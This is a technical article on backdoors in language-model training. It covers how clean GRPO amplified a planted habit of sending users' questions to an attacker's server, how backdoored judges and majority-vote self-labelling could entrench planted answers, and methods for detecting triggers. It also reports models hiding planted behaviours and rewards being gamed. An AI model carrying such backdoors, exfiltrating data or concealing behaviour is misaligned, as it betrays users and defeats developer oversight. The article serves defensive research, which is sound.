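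Rewriting every example is a particular problem for judging data because it can erase the differences in style and clarity that a judge is supposed to notice and that the scores describe. For this reason, Tong and colleagues reject defences that alter the input.

Developers can also vet only the data they can see. Most teams start from a base model that another organisation trained on web text, and they cannot inspect its training documents. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, far more than the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in their experiments. If the base model already contains a backdoor, vetting the seed set won't reveal it, so developers have to find it by testing the model.

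## Testing the model for hidden backdoors before and during training

A model that passes every test before training can still develop harmful behaviour during training, even on clean data. Reinforcement learning makes behaviours that earn more reward than the alternatives more common, including planted behaviours that were too rare for the tests to catch. Testing therefore has to continue during training.

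### How clean training strengthens a dormant backdoor

*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* describes an experiment on two models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on data that included some poisoned examples, in which the model sent the user's question to an attacker's server and used the reply in its answer. After fine-tuning, this behavior was barely detectable because the models contacted the server in only 0–0.2% of their answers. The researchers then trained both models with GRPO on clean questions, using an unaltered reward for correct answers.

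The server returned correct answers, so training rewarded the models for contacting it. The contact rate rose to 40–98% across runs on training questions and to 13–30% on held-out questions from two other datasets. Qwen3-8B showed no sign of contacting the server for the first 144 training steps, but by step 300 it did so almost every time. A developer who tested it at step 140 would probably have missed this behavior.

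The cause lies in GRPO's comparison within each group of answers. It turns an answer's reward $R_i$ into an advantage, which sets how strongly training reinforces that answer:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

Suppose the model writes four answers to a hard question, and only the one that used the server is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, which gives the correct answer an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. If all four are right, every advantage is zero and training doesn't reinforce the habit. Training therefore reinforces the habit most on questions that the model can't yet answer unaided.

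In Qwen3-8B, answers that used the server began to show a higher average advantage around step 80, well before the habit became common. Their advantage peaked near 0.9 around step 175. (The paper also gives the rate of server use as exactly zero until step 144. Some calls must have happened earlier to earn an advantage, so they were presumably too few to register.)

A simplified model, separate from the paper, shows why such a habit can stay invisible for so long. Let $p_t$ be the share of answers that show the habit at step $t$, and let $\Delta$ be the extra reward those answers earn. If each step reweights answers by the exponential of their reward, the odds of the habit change by a constant factor:

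$$\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}}=e^{\eta\Delta}\,\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the step size. If the odds of a behavior double between checks, a behavior that starts at a probability of 0.1% reaches about 3% after five checks and about 50% after ten. A behavior that gets less reward than the alternatives becomes less likely, and one that the model never samples cannot become more likely.

When the researchers planted a weaker seed, 600 steps of the same training failed to amplify it. The training may have failed because it sampled too few calls, though this has not been established. The Qwen runs produced 64 answers per step, so a habit that starts at 0.2% appears about once every eight steps. One that starts at 1 in 100,000 would most likely not appear at all in 600 steps.

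A second version of the attack added a trigger, a stock instruction found in many multiple-choice datasets. Qwen3-8B's rate of server use on held-out questions rose from about 1% to 30% with the trigger and stayed at zero without it. Haiku's rate reached about 73% with the trigger and stayed around 7% without it. In this version, about 40 to 45 poisoned examples had a similar effect on Qwen3-8B to roughly 3,000 in the version without a trigger.

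The attacker could also use the server to change what the model said elsewhere. When the server's replies recommended one brand of 3D printer, Qwen3-8B learned to copy the recommendation, and its mentions of that brand on held-out questions about printers rose from 7% to 68%. Haiku refused to copy the advertising, which the researchers credit to its safety training. But it still sent users' questions to the server, because forwarding a question involved nothing it had learned to refuse. Advertising may be an easy case. When the replies contained insecure code instead, Qwen3-8B's rate of insecure answers rose from 6% to 72%, even when it did not contact the server.

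The conditions favoured the attacker because the server held the answer to every training and test question, and the training environment allowed outgoing connections. Blocking those connections would stop this particular attack even if the developer never found the backdoor.

### What changes when the judge has the same backdoor

The reward in these experiments came from known correct answers, not from the model. A planted habit could spread only by helping the model reach those answers, so the attacker needed a server that had them. In self-judged training, $\Delta$ depends on the judge's scores. If the judge also carries the backdoor, it can reward the habit even when the habit doesn't help the model answer correctly, and the attacker no longer needs a server.

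If ordinary answers score 3 out of 5, a sound judge might give the planted behaviour a 1 ($\Delta$ = −2), while a backdoored judge like Tong and colleagues' might give it a 5 ($\Delta$ = +2).

In a self-judged loop, a developer would also lose a warning sign. In one of the Qwen3-8B runs, accuracy on the training questions rose from 44% to 97% while server use rose from 2% to 97%. A jump that large is a reason to investigate, and an investigator can check the model's answers against the known ones. In a self-judged loop the reward would rise too, but this would show only that the judge was scoring the generator's answers more highly. If the generator and judge share weights, an update that strengthens the habit could also strengthen the judge's approval of it, and $\Delta$ would then grow from round to round. Ordinary training could instead reduce the judge's bias before the generator learns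 to exploit it, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

### How much a clean test result proves

If a behaviour occurs with probability $p$ in each independent trial, the chance of not seeing it in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. This chance is about 5% when $p$ is 1% and $n$ is 300, so a developer who never sees the behaviour in 300 trials can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below about 1%. That bound is too high to be useful here, because the habit in the server experiment started at 0.2% or less. Lowering the bound to 0.2% takes about 1,500 trials without seeing the behaviour, and 0.1% takes about 3,000.

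These bounds apply only to prompts like the ones in the test. If a trigger occurs in 1 of every 10,000 prompts, a random sample of 1,000 will contain no example of it with probability

$$0.9999^{1000}\approx 0.905$$

so the test misses the trigger about 90% of the time. A 95% chance of including it at least once takes about 30,000 prompts. If the backdoor responds to its trigger only 30% of the time, as Qwen3-8B's did on held-out questions, a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour takes about 100,000.

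Training may use far more prompts than any test. In 100,000 training prompts, the same trigger would appear about ten times, and the model would generate several answers each time. Reinforcement learning can therefore find and reward a behaviour that a careful developer's test missed.

### Methods that search for the backdoor

Asking the model takes less effort than any other method. According to *AuditBench* (2026), which tests auditing methods on models with planted behaviours, such models often admit to the behaviour when asked directly. Further training can teach them not to admit it, so a denial is very weak evidence that the behaviour is absent.

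Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, feed a model's output back to it as the next prompt. Over several steps, the text tends to drift towards the fine-tuning material and may reach the trigger. They tested this on six backdoored models, using 20 ordinary opening prompts for each, with each prompt starting a chain of up to ten steps. The method exposed the backdoor at least once in five of the models. Of the chains the test flagged, 92% came from backdoored models, but only 19.2% of the chains on backdoored models revealed anything.

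This was an easy test, since backdoor samples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data. Even so, in two of the five models, the test detected the backdoor on only one of 20 prompts. If that is their true rate, another 20 prompts would miss the backdoor 36% of the time. For one of these two models, Llama-3.2, the clean version produced more alarms than the backdoored version. Stopping the chains after four steps removed those false alarms and still detected all five backdoors, so short chains are the better choice.

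A developer with access to the weights can look for the trigger itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that prompts a model with the special markers used to structure conversations. A backdoored model often responds with fragments of the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner extracts suspicious phrases from these fragments and ranks them by how much they draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and how predictable they make its output. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger or the harmful behaviour in advance.

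*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models poisoned with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% by the formula above. Microsoft warns that the scanner has more difficulty with backdoors whose output varies, such as those that produce insecure code. A backdoored judge that always gives the top score has a nearly fixed output, so the scanner may work better on judges than on generators, but this is untested.

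In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried a more laborious search on about 800 backdoored models. They added each of some 24,000 words and word fragments to about 150 prompts, then ranked the words and fragments by how often they caused the harmful behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings. Three methods that used the model's gradients to construct a trigger never found the planted one, but instead found general-purpose strings that broke the model's safety training.

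Some of these backdoors made a model classify harmful requests as safe, which is close to what an attacker would want from a judge. The strongest succeeded 70% to 100% of the time in five of the six models tested. The search also takes less compute for a judge because each of its 3.6 million runs needs to produce only a one-word verdict. However, Hughes and colleagues had put the planted trigger on the list of candidates. A developer's list would include the trigger if it were a single common word, but probably not if it were a whole phrase. High rankings can also be misleading. In one classifier, 97% of random candidates changed the verdict, so the trigger's first place was uninformative.

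A search for a backdoor can be useful if it gets close to the trigger, even if it doesn't activate the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger was the word "deployment" between vertical bars. The paper's search method ranked prompts about deployment first. None of them set off the planted behaviour, but a person reading the list would have a good idea of what to try next.

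Another approach is to train the model to name its own trigger. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) first train the model on reversed fine-tuning examples, so that it learns to predict a prompt from its answer. They then ask it to propose triggers, attach each proposal to requests it should refuse, and reward proposals that are short and bring out the harmful behaviour. Across five backdoors, the score for overlap between the proposed and true triggers rose from at most 0.008 to between 0.54 and 1.00, where 1 is an exact match. Training the model to behave properly despite the recovered triggers then cut the jailbreak backdoor's success rate from 79.4% to 4.7% and left no backdoor above about 5%.

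The method requires the developer to know what the backdoor does and to have the poisoned fine-tuning data, which rules it out for most downloaded models. It better suits a developer who still has the seed data and has already seen something suspicious. A separate model should judge whether each proposed trigger worked, because the backdoored model might classify its own harmful responses as harmless and fail to reward the true trigger.

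Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, present a method that doesn't need poisoned data. They fine-tune hundreds of copies of one base model, each with a known planted behaviour, and train an adapter, a small set of additional weights, that makes every copy describe its planted behaviour. They can then add the same adapter to any other model fine-tuned from that base. With it, an AI investigator identified hidden behaviours in the AuditBench models 59% of the time, against 53% with the next-best tool, although the investigator had ten guesses per model.

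An adapter trained on the starting checkpoint could check every later checkpoint in a self-judged loop, but it is less suited to finding a backdoor that was there from the start. For two behaviours that Shenoy and colleagues tested both ways, reporting rates were 22% and 26% when the behaviour was added after the adapter was trained, but 8% and 10% when the base model already had it. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) found that the adapter's reporting rate varied from zero to 100% across eight fine-tuned models.

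Reviewing transcripts worked badly in the server experiment. Meta's Llama Guard 3, a classifier for harmful content, flagged 13 of 409 training transcripts, but none of the 13 contained a call to the server. The researchers also used Claude Haiku as an auditor and refined its instructions several times. The final version told it to look for requests to outside addresses, yet only 1 of its 22 flags was correct. A simple program that counted outgoing connections would probably have done better, because the prompts offered the model no tools and any connection was therefore abnormal.

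The methods differ in what they require, which largely determines when a developer can use them.

| Method | What the developer needs | When it is most useful |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | Text access | As a first look at any checkpoint |
| Feeding output back | Text access and a way to recognise harmful output | On downloading a model |
| Microsoft's scanner | The weights | Before the first round, and after an alarm |
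| Word-by-word search | A specific behaviour to look for and a large computing budget | On the judge, because verdicts are short |
| Training the model to name its trigger | The weights, the poisoned data and knowledge of the behaviour | After an alarm, to guide removal |
| Self-report adapter | The weights and hundreds of fine-tuned copies of the base model | For repeated checks on models from one base |
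| Connection and action logs | Access to the training environment | Throughout training |

None of these methods can prove that a model has no backdoors, and most researchers tested them on backdoors they had planted themselves. Using two methods that rely on different evidence, such as the scanner and the connection logs, makes more sense than repeating one.

### OpenAI's goblins

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), staff noticed in November 2025 that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, but they did not find the level especially alarming. After GPT-5.4 came out, a second investigation traced the increase to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which had been favouring answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The server experiment's paper also cites this episode, but describes the reward fault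 as unnoticed until a leaked system prompt drew public attention.

OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and picked up the habit. Wired magazine did not report on an instruction telling OpenAI's coding tool not to mention goblins until late April, according to PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*. By OpenAI's account, staff had noticed the habit months before the public did, but not its cause.

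This case shows a habit spreading beyond the setting that rewarded it. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, but mentions also rose in training samples without that personality. OpenAI partly attributes this to a feedback loop, in which answers containing the habit became fine-tuning data and made the model even more likely to repeat it. There was no attacker, and OpenAI does not say whether a model produced the faulty reward, so this is not a known case of self-judged training going wrong.

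In the investigation, OpenAI also compared the rewards for answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The Nerdy reward was higher for answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets it examined. Developers can run this comparison on any word or action they can detect automatically. In the server experiment, a reward gap of this kind appeared before the habit became common.

### A routine for each round

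Before the first round, the developer should scan the starting checkpoint and run a fixed set of tests on it to establish a baseline. The tests should use the same prompts and sampling settings every time and cover the model as both generator and judge. For the generator, about 3,000 trials are enough to detect behaviours that occur in 0.1% of answers to ordinary prompts. For the judge, the set should include pairs of answers that differ in only one feature, such as an odd phrase or a brand name, so that any change in the score difference is easy to see. The set should also include the hidden-answer check, a comparison with known correct answers. The developer should keep all of this material out of training.

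Fixed tests cover only what the developer thought of in advance, so software should also monitor the answers that training generates anyway. It should count rare actions, such as outgoing connections, tool calls and unusual commands, and track sudden rises in particular words. For each, it should log how often it occurs and how much reward it earns compared with other answers to the same prompt. The counts need to be frequent because behavior can change quickly. In the trigger version of the server attack, Haiku's rate went from near its baseline to 73% in about 50 steps, and a round of training can easily be longer than that.

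Before training begins, the developer should decide which test results will stop it, because a rising reward makes it tempting to explain an alarm away. Suppose an action normally appears in 0.1% of answers, or about 3 times in 3,000. Stopping when it appears nine or more times in 3,000 answers would cause a false alarm in roughly one check out of 260, and would catch a rise to 0.5% about 96% of the time. But tracking 20 such actions would cause a false alarm about every 13 checks, so a sensible first response is to pause training and repeat the test on new samples. If the environment is supposed to have no network access, a single connection to an unknown server should stop the run immediately.

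Going back to an earlier checkpoint is safe only if nobody has altered it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on secret modifications to AI systems, recommends strict access controls, tamper-proof logs and auditable records of training data. One way to apply these ideas to a training loop is to sign each checkpoint. After each round, software computes a cryptographic hash of the weights and signs it with a private key that the training machines cannot read. The signed record should also include hashes of the round's data, the judge's instructions, the training code and the previous checkpoint. Anyone with the matching public key can then detect a substituted file or a missing round. The record should also include the test results, because a signature doesn't show whether the weights were clean when the software signed them.

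When an alarm proves genuine, the last checkpoint that passed its tests may be the wrong place to restart. Qwen3-8B would probably have passed at step 140, but it already carried the backdoor, and restarting from there under the same conditions would probably have amplified it again. The developer needs to use the provenance records to find a checkpoint from before the suspect data entered training, and restart from that one. If the backdoor came with the downloaded model, no checkpoint in the run is safe, and the developer must either switch to a different base model or try to remove the backdoor.

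Before training resumes, the developer must remove the suspect data and every answer, score and preference pair the model has produced since that data was added. Otherwise the model's own output could restore the behaviour, much as fine-tuning on earlier answers helped spread the goblins. The developer should then add the behaviour to the fixed tests and watch the repeated run past the point where the first one failed, because amplification can begin at different times in different runs.

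## Limiting what the model learns from its own labels

Self-labelling rewards a model for giving its own most common answer, so it needs no answer key. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, from 32.7% to 73.0% on a standard set of 500 problems. But because the label depends only on how common an answer is, an attacker who can make a wrong answer the most common one can get training to reward it.

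### How a vote becomes a label

The best-known version is test-time reinforcement learning, which *TTRL* (2025) introduced. It trains the model on the same unlabelled questions that the model has to answer. For a question $x$, the model writes a set of answers $Y$, and each answer $y$ earns the reward

$$r(x,y)=\mathbf 1\big[\operatorname{ans}(y)=\operatorname{maj}(Y)\big]$$

Here $\operatorname{ans}(y)$ is the final answer that software extracts from $y$, and $\operatorname{maj}(Y)$ is the most common final answer in the set. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, regardless of which answer is correct.

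This creates a feedback loop with three steps:

1. The most common answer becomes the label.
2. Training makes answers that match the label more likely.
3. The same answer is now more common, so it wins the next vote more reliably.

Suppose a question has two answers, A and B, and each vote counts 64 samples. If the model gives A 55% of the time, A wins about 75% of the votes, B wins about 18%, and the rest are ties. Once training has raised A's share to 65%, A wins about 99% of the votes.

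Voting favors A whether A is right or wrong. When A is right, the vote gives the correct label 75% of the time, compared with 55% for a single sample. But voting makes the label worse if A is wrong, because the right answer wins only 18% of the votes even though the model gives it 45% of the time. According to *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the method should help as long as voting is more accurate than single answers in every round.

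He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out how far one round can push the model. Let $p$ be the winning answer's share before the round and $p^*$ the highest share it can reach afterwards. Their result amounts to

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting away from the model as it stood at the start of the round. With $\beta=1$, a share of 55% can rise to at most 77%. With $\beta=10$, it can rise to about 57%. A real training step covers only part of that distance, but the next round starts from the new share. He and colleagues proved that the model ends up giving the initial winner every time, provided that the same answer keeps winning and its share keeps growing. In a close vote the first condition may fail, so luck in the early rounds can decide which answer takes over.

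A developer could instead measure drift from the original model, so that the limit would apply to the whole run. This helps only if $\beta$ is fairly large, because at $\beta=0.1$ the odds can still grow by a factor of about 22,000. In experiments by He and colleagues that varied the penalty and other settings, nearly all runs eventually got worse.

Counting more samples does not solve the problem either. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of wrong labels. One is bad luck in a small sample, which becomes exponentially rarer as the sample grows. The other is that the model favours the wrong answer, in which case a larger sample makes the wrong label more likely. In the example, counting about 540 samples instead of 64 would raise a wrong answer's win rate from 75% to 99%. The size of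 the majority can't be used to detect these errors, because a wrong answer can win by as large a margin as a right one.

### When the reward rises and accuracy falls

He et al. compared training on majority-vote answers with training on true answers, using Qwen3-1.7B and about 17,000 mathematics problems. Majority-vote training did as well or better at first, but then accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

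*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an extreme example. By step 846, Qwen2.5-3B had learned to answer 0 to unrelated science questions. On a question about a sugar solution, it worked out the correct figure of 68.4 grams but still gave 0 as its final answer. All the samples agreed, so the model earned full reward, and a developer watching only the reward would have missed the failure.

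Wrong labels don't always do this much damage. He et al. found that training on small datasets avoided collapse, even when every initial majority was wrong. They also trained a model on single problems, rewarding its confidence instead of using votes. Its most highly rewarded answers to these problems were mostly wrong, but it learned to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that majority-vote rewards can track verified ones, but says that when label-free training works is still an open question.

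This is some comfort to a developer who cares about average accuracy, but much less to one who expects an attack. In another test with the confidence reward, He and colleagues trained a model on each of 25 problems separately. The model's main answer changed between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22, training increased the model's confidence in its existing main answer. If a model's overall score can improve while its confidence in particular wrong answers grows, an attacker who targets only a few questions can succeed without lowering the score.

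### How a trigger uses the same process

Suppose a backdoored model in the 64-sample vote answers a question correctly 65% of the time without the trigger, but gives one particular wrong answer 55% of the time when the trigger is present. Without the trigger, the label is right in about 99% of votes. With it, the wrong answer wins about 75% of votes, and training then makes that answer more common. Once it makes up 65% of the samples, it wins almost every vote.

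Self-labelling works against a weaker backdoor. If the trigger produces the wrong answer only 30% of the time and all the other answers are right, the wrong answer is almost never chosen as the label, so each round trains the model away from the planted behaviour. To benefit from self-labelling, the attacker has to make the wrong answer more common than any other answer.

A planted answer wins the vote more easily on hard questions. If the right answer has a 25% share and the other answers are scattered, a planted answer with a 30% share wins about two times in three. Other training can also lift a planted answer over the threshold, as GRPO with a sound reward did for the habit of contacting an attacker's server.

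These figures are only an illustration, because nobody appears to have planted a trigger in a language model and tracked it through majority-vote training. The closest measurements come from image classifiers and from experiments that added unwanted prompts to a language model's training questions.

### What happened with image classifiers

*Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) describes an attack on classifiers that learn from a few labelled images and from their own guesses about many unlabelled ones. An outsider who uploads images to the internet can influence those guesses, even though they can't label the images.

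Carlini added a series of images that changed gradually from one the classifier would label correctly to a target the attacker wanted mislabelled. The classifier learned the first image, gave its label to the next, trained on that guess, and continued along the series. In one run, it had learned the first image after about ten passes through the data and mislabelled the target by the eightieth.

Across three datasets and three training methods, the attack succeeded in 67% of trials when the added images made up 0.1% of the unlabelled data, and in 91% when they made up 0.5%. Accuracy on other images stayed normal. More accurate training methods were more vulnerable, and Carlini suspects this is because they learn more from unlabelled data. More trusted labels helped some methods but not others. When Carlini increased the labelled images from 40 to 4,000, the attack's success rate fell from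 five in eight to one in eight for one method, but stayed at seven in eight for another.

This attack changes the label of one chosen image and uses no trigger, so it is not a backdoor. In *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied backdoors. They started with a classifier that predicted the attacker's chosen class whenever a small patch appeared in the corner of an image. They then discarded the original labels and retrained the classifier on its own predicted labels.

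When the classifier labelled only new, clean images, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 0.8%, and accuracy dropped by just over one percentage point. When 10% of the new images contained the patch, the success rate stayed at 100%. The classifier assigned those images to the attacker's class and then learned from those labels. The backdoor also survived when the new images were clean but the classifier relabelled the original poisoned images as well.

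Pal and colleagues then heavily cropped and flipped the original images before the classifier labelled them. This often damaged the patch, so the classifier was less likely to predict the attacker's class. They trained it on the unaltered originals with these labels, which weakened the link between the patch and that class. They did not alter the new images. When 1% of the new images contained the patch, the attack success rate fell to between 2% and 5%, but when 10% did, it fell only to between 51% and 75%. The treatment also lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 points.

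Self-training weakened the backdoor when the trigger was missing from the training images or damaged before labelling. It preserved the backdoor when the classifier saw the intact trigger and then trained on its own prediction.

For a language model, the nearest equivalent to altering an image is rephrasing a question. *Co-rewarding* (2025) takes votes on both the original question and a rephrased version. On three Qwen models, its labels stayed accurate in training runs where the accuracy of ordinary majority labels fell sharply. But in Wang and colleagues' tests of vote reliability, a closely related method, Co-Reward, collapsed in three of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, as often as plain voting did. Rephrasing could also remove a backdoor trigger that consists of an odd word, though *Co-rewarding* did not test backdoors. It would not help if the trigger were the topic of the question,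 or if the rephrased text kept the odd word.

### Adding unwanted prompts to the training questions

The method in *TTRL* trains a model on whatever questions it receives, so an attacker who can send questions can influence training. Khattar and colleagues tested this in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The same model wrote the answers and supplied the labels, so their results are direct evidence about self-labelling.

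The experiments used five models from the Qwen and Llama families, with between 500 million and 8 billion parameters. The training data combined questions from AMC, a set of competition mathematics problems, with 60% as many harmful requests that attempt to get round a model's safety training. Each training run took its harmful requests from one of three collections and lasted 250 steps, with 64 votes per prompt. Each model was then tested on unseen requests from the same collection. A separate experiment added 50 harmless prompts, each asking the model to follow ordinary instructions, and tested the models on requests from the JailbreakV-28k collection.

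The table gives the attack success rate before and after training, as a percentage.

| Model | JailbreakV-28k requests added | WildJailbreak requests added | Llama Artifacts requests added | Harmless prompts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27 → 5 | 41 → 3 | 74 → 0 | 27 → 38 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22 → 10 | 36 → 2 | 82 → 94 | 22 → 25 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9 → 2 | 6 → 1 | 18 → 0 | 9 → 22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 → 1 | 35 → 16 | 8 → 0 | 4 → 20 |
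| Llama-3-8B | 1 → 1 | 3 → 0 | 90 → 88 | 1 → 3 |

Adding harmful requests lowered the attack success rate in 13 of 15 cases, left it unchanged in one, and raised it from 82% to 94% in the other. Khattar and colleagues explain this as amplification, in which the model's usual response, whether refusal or compliance, wins the vote and becomes more common.

That explanation doesn't fit every row. Qwen2.5-0.5B complied with 74% of the Llama Artifacts requests at the start and none at the end. The likely reason is that the software took the last word or symbol of each response as its label. Refusals tend to end in the same few ways, while harmful responses end in many, so a refusal can supply the most common label even when most responses are harmful. This method would also help an attacker whose backdoor always produces the same output, because every triggered response would count towards the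 same label.

The harmless prompts instead raised attack success in all five models. Khattar and colleagues suggest that the models learned to follow instructions more readily, including harmful ones. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the 3-point rise may be noise, since its rate moved between 21% and 25% during training on mathematics alone. The rises of 11 to 16 points in three of the other models are less likely to be noise. A filter that removed only harmful prompts would not have prevented them.

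Adding harmful or harmless prompts also made the training less useful for mathematics. With harmful requests, every model's accuracy ended 1.5 to 14 points lower than after training on mathematics alone, although the researchers had lengthened these runs so that the models saw as many mathematics questions. Llama-3.2-3B rose from 22.0% to 31.5% with mathematics alone, but fell to 18.1% with the JailbreakV-28k requests added and to 16.9% with harmless prompts added. In the logs, models reused stock phrases for many different problems, and one often gave the answer as 0. An attacker could therefore damage a model even with requests that it refuses.

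### Pairing a harmful request with a mathematics question

Khattar and colleagues also tried prompts that combined a harmful request with a mathematics question, so that the model had to answer both to earn the reward. Software identified the most common mathematical answer by vote. If most responses with that answer also complied with the harmful request, training rewarded both the answer and the compliance. Guo and colleagues' poisoned prompts worked in much the same way, except that a reliable checker supplied the reward instead of a vote.

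For Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate on JailbreakV-28k requests rose from about 1% to 45%, and math accuracy fell to 3.3%. Both Qwen models in the main test also became more harmful. The paired prompts made up all of the training data, so these results apply to a powerful attacker.

The outcome also depended on which harmful requests the prompts contained. When Khattar and colleagues built Llama-3-8B's prompts from a different collection, the attack success rate rose until about step 100 and then returned to normal. When they made a similar change for a Qwen model, its harmful behaviour did not increase, though it stopped improving at mathematics. The attack is a real risk, but it does not work reliably, at least in the form they tested.

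### Filtering by answer type

Khattar and colleagues tested one defence, a filter that gives no reward when the most common answer isn't a number. With ordinary harmful requests, the filter worked on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which kept its gains in mathematics and refused about as often as before. With the paired prompts, it failed on both Qwen models because the responses contained a number as well as the harmful text. It would also fail against a trigger that replaces one number with another.

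The filter should cancel the reward when a response has no answer, rather than count the missing answer as a vote for a shared one. In some early experiments, Khattar and colleagues gave every response without a number the same empty label. These responses then counted as agreeing with one another, which strengthened refusals further in some cases.

### Abstaining when votes are close

Yu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found that most of the wrong reward came from answers with a moderate level of agreement, and that GRPO's comparison within each group could amplify it. This can happen because GRPO's formula gives each response that matches the winning answer a larger advantage when that answer has less support. The advantage is 2.0 if the answer's share is 20%, and about 0.23 if its share is 95%.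 Yu and colleagues left out the ambiguous responses and replaced the group comparison with fixed advantages. Together with a further stage of training on selected responses, these changes outperformed earlier versions of the method on three models.

A simple rule would be to skip any question on which no answer gets at least 42 of the 64 votes. A planted answer that the model gives 55% of the time would reach that threshold only about 6% of the time, while one it gives 80% of the time would almost always reach it. The rule therefore stops a backdoor that barely wins the vote but not a strong one. It also discards many of the hard questions that the model could learn most from.

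In their work on vote reliability, Wang and colleagues made smaller updates on close votes instead of skipping them. They also saved the model's responses once all of its answers to a question agreed. If a later vote favoured a different answer, they discarded the new label and trained on the saved responses. Removing this safeguard lowered one model's score from 58.4% to 56.3%. The safeguard would protect a correct answer from an attacker's later prompts, but it would also preserve a planted answer that had been saved first.

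### Weighting votes by confidence

Another approach gives more weight to answers in which the model was more confident. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, choose the label

$$o^*=\arg\max_a\sum_i C_i\,\mathbf 1[\operatorname{ans}(o_i)=a]$$

where $o_i$ is a response and $C_i$ measures how strongly the model favoured a few candidates for each next word, averaged over the steps of its reasoning. A correct answer that the model gives rarely but confidently can then beat a common one that it gives with hesitation. The full method, which also assigns different labels to subgroups of responses, raised Qwen3-8B's average over four mathematics benchmarks from 58.2% with plain voting to 62.2%.

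The confidence scores come from the model in training, so a backdoor can affect them too. Suppose the right answer gets 40 votes and a planted one gets 24, so the planted answer loses a plain vote. If the trigger makes the model 1.7 times as confident in the planted answer as in the right one, the planted answer's weighted total is 40.8 and it wins. Confidence weighting could therefore help a backdoor that plain voting would have removed. Nobody seems to have tested this, but triggers often make a model's output unusually predictable, which is one of the signs Microsoft's scanner checks for.

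### Checking answers with tools

Liao and colleagues bring in evidence from outside the model. A language model acting as verifier turns the calculations in each response into a short Python program, and an interpreter runs it. If the program's output matches the response's final answer, that response counts as $\omega$ votes instead of one:

$$\tilde y=\arg\max_a\sum_i\big[1+(\omega-1)v_i\big]\,\mathbf 1[\hat a_i=a]$$

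Here $\hat a_i$ is the response's final answer, and $v_i$ is 1 if it passed the check and 0 otherwise. Suppose $\omega=5$, a wrong answer has 44 votes, and the right one has 20. If seven of the right responses pass the check and none of the wrong ones do, the right answer wins by 48 to 44.

Tool-checked voting improved on plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. On 2024 problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. The advantage was larger on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, where a logic solver replaced the Python interpreter. Plain voting lowered accuracy on these puzzles from 52.1% to 48.6%, while tool-checked voting raised it to 78.5%.

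The weak point is the verifier, which was right only about 73% of the time on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's responses. An interpreter runs a program exactly as written, but the program may calculate the wrong thing. In the example, if two of the 44 wrong responses also passed, the wrong answer would win by 52 to 48. Liao and colleagues therefore advise against discarding every response that fails, which gave less reliable results than adding weight to those that passed. With a very weak verifier, the labels became less stable than under plain voting.

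Liao and colleagues also let the model in training act as its own verifier. Self-verification beat plain voting for all three models tested, but a separate verifier did better, by 4.1 points for one model and 0.2 points for the other two. They did not test an attack. If the model has a backdoor, a trigger in the question could affect both the answer and the program that checks it, so a separate verifier is safer even where the gain in accuracy is small. The method works only for tasks that a tool can check, which excludes most open-ended writing.

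### Keeping untrusted prompts out of updates

A model can answer a prompt without learning from it, so the developer can make it a rule to train only on prompts of known origin. Someone who sends questions to the released system then can't influence the labels it learns from. *Test-Time Training Undermines Existing Safety Guardrails* found that letting a model update its weights while in use consistently raised attack success rates, which is another reason for the rule. The rule also guards against undiscovered attacks that depend on the attacker's prompts entering training.

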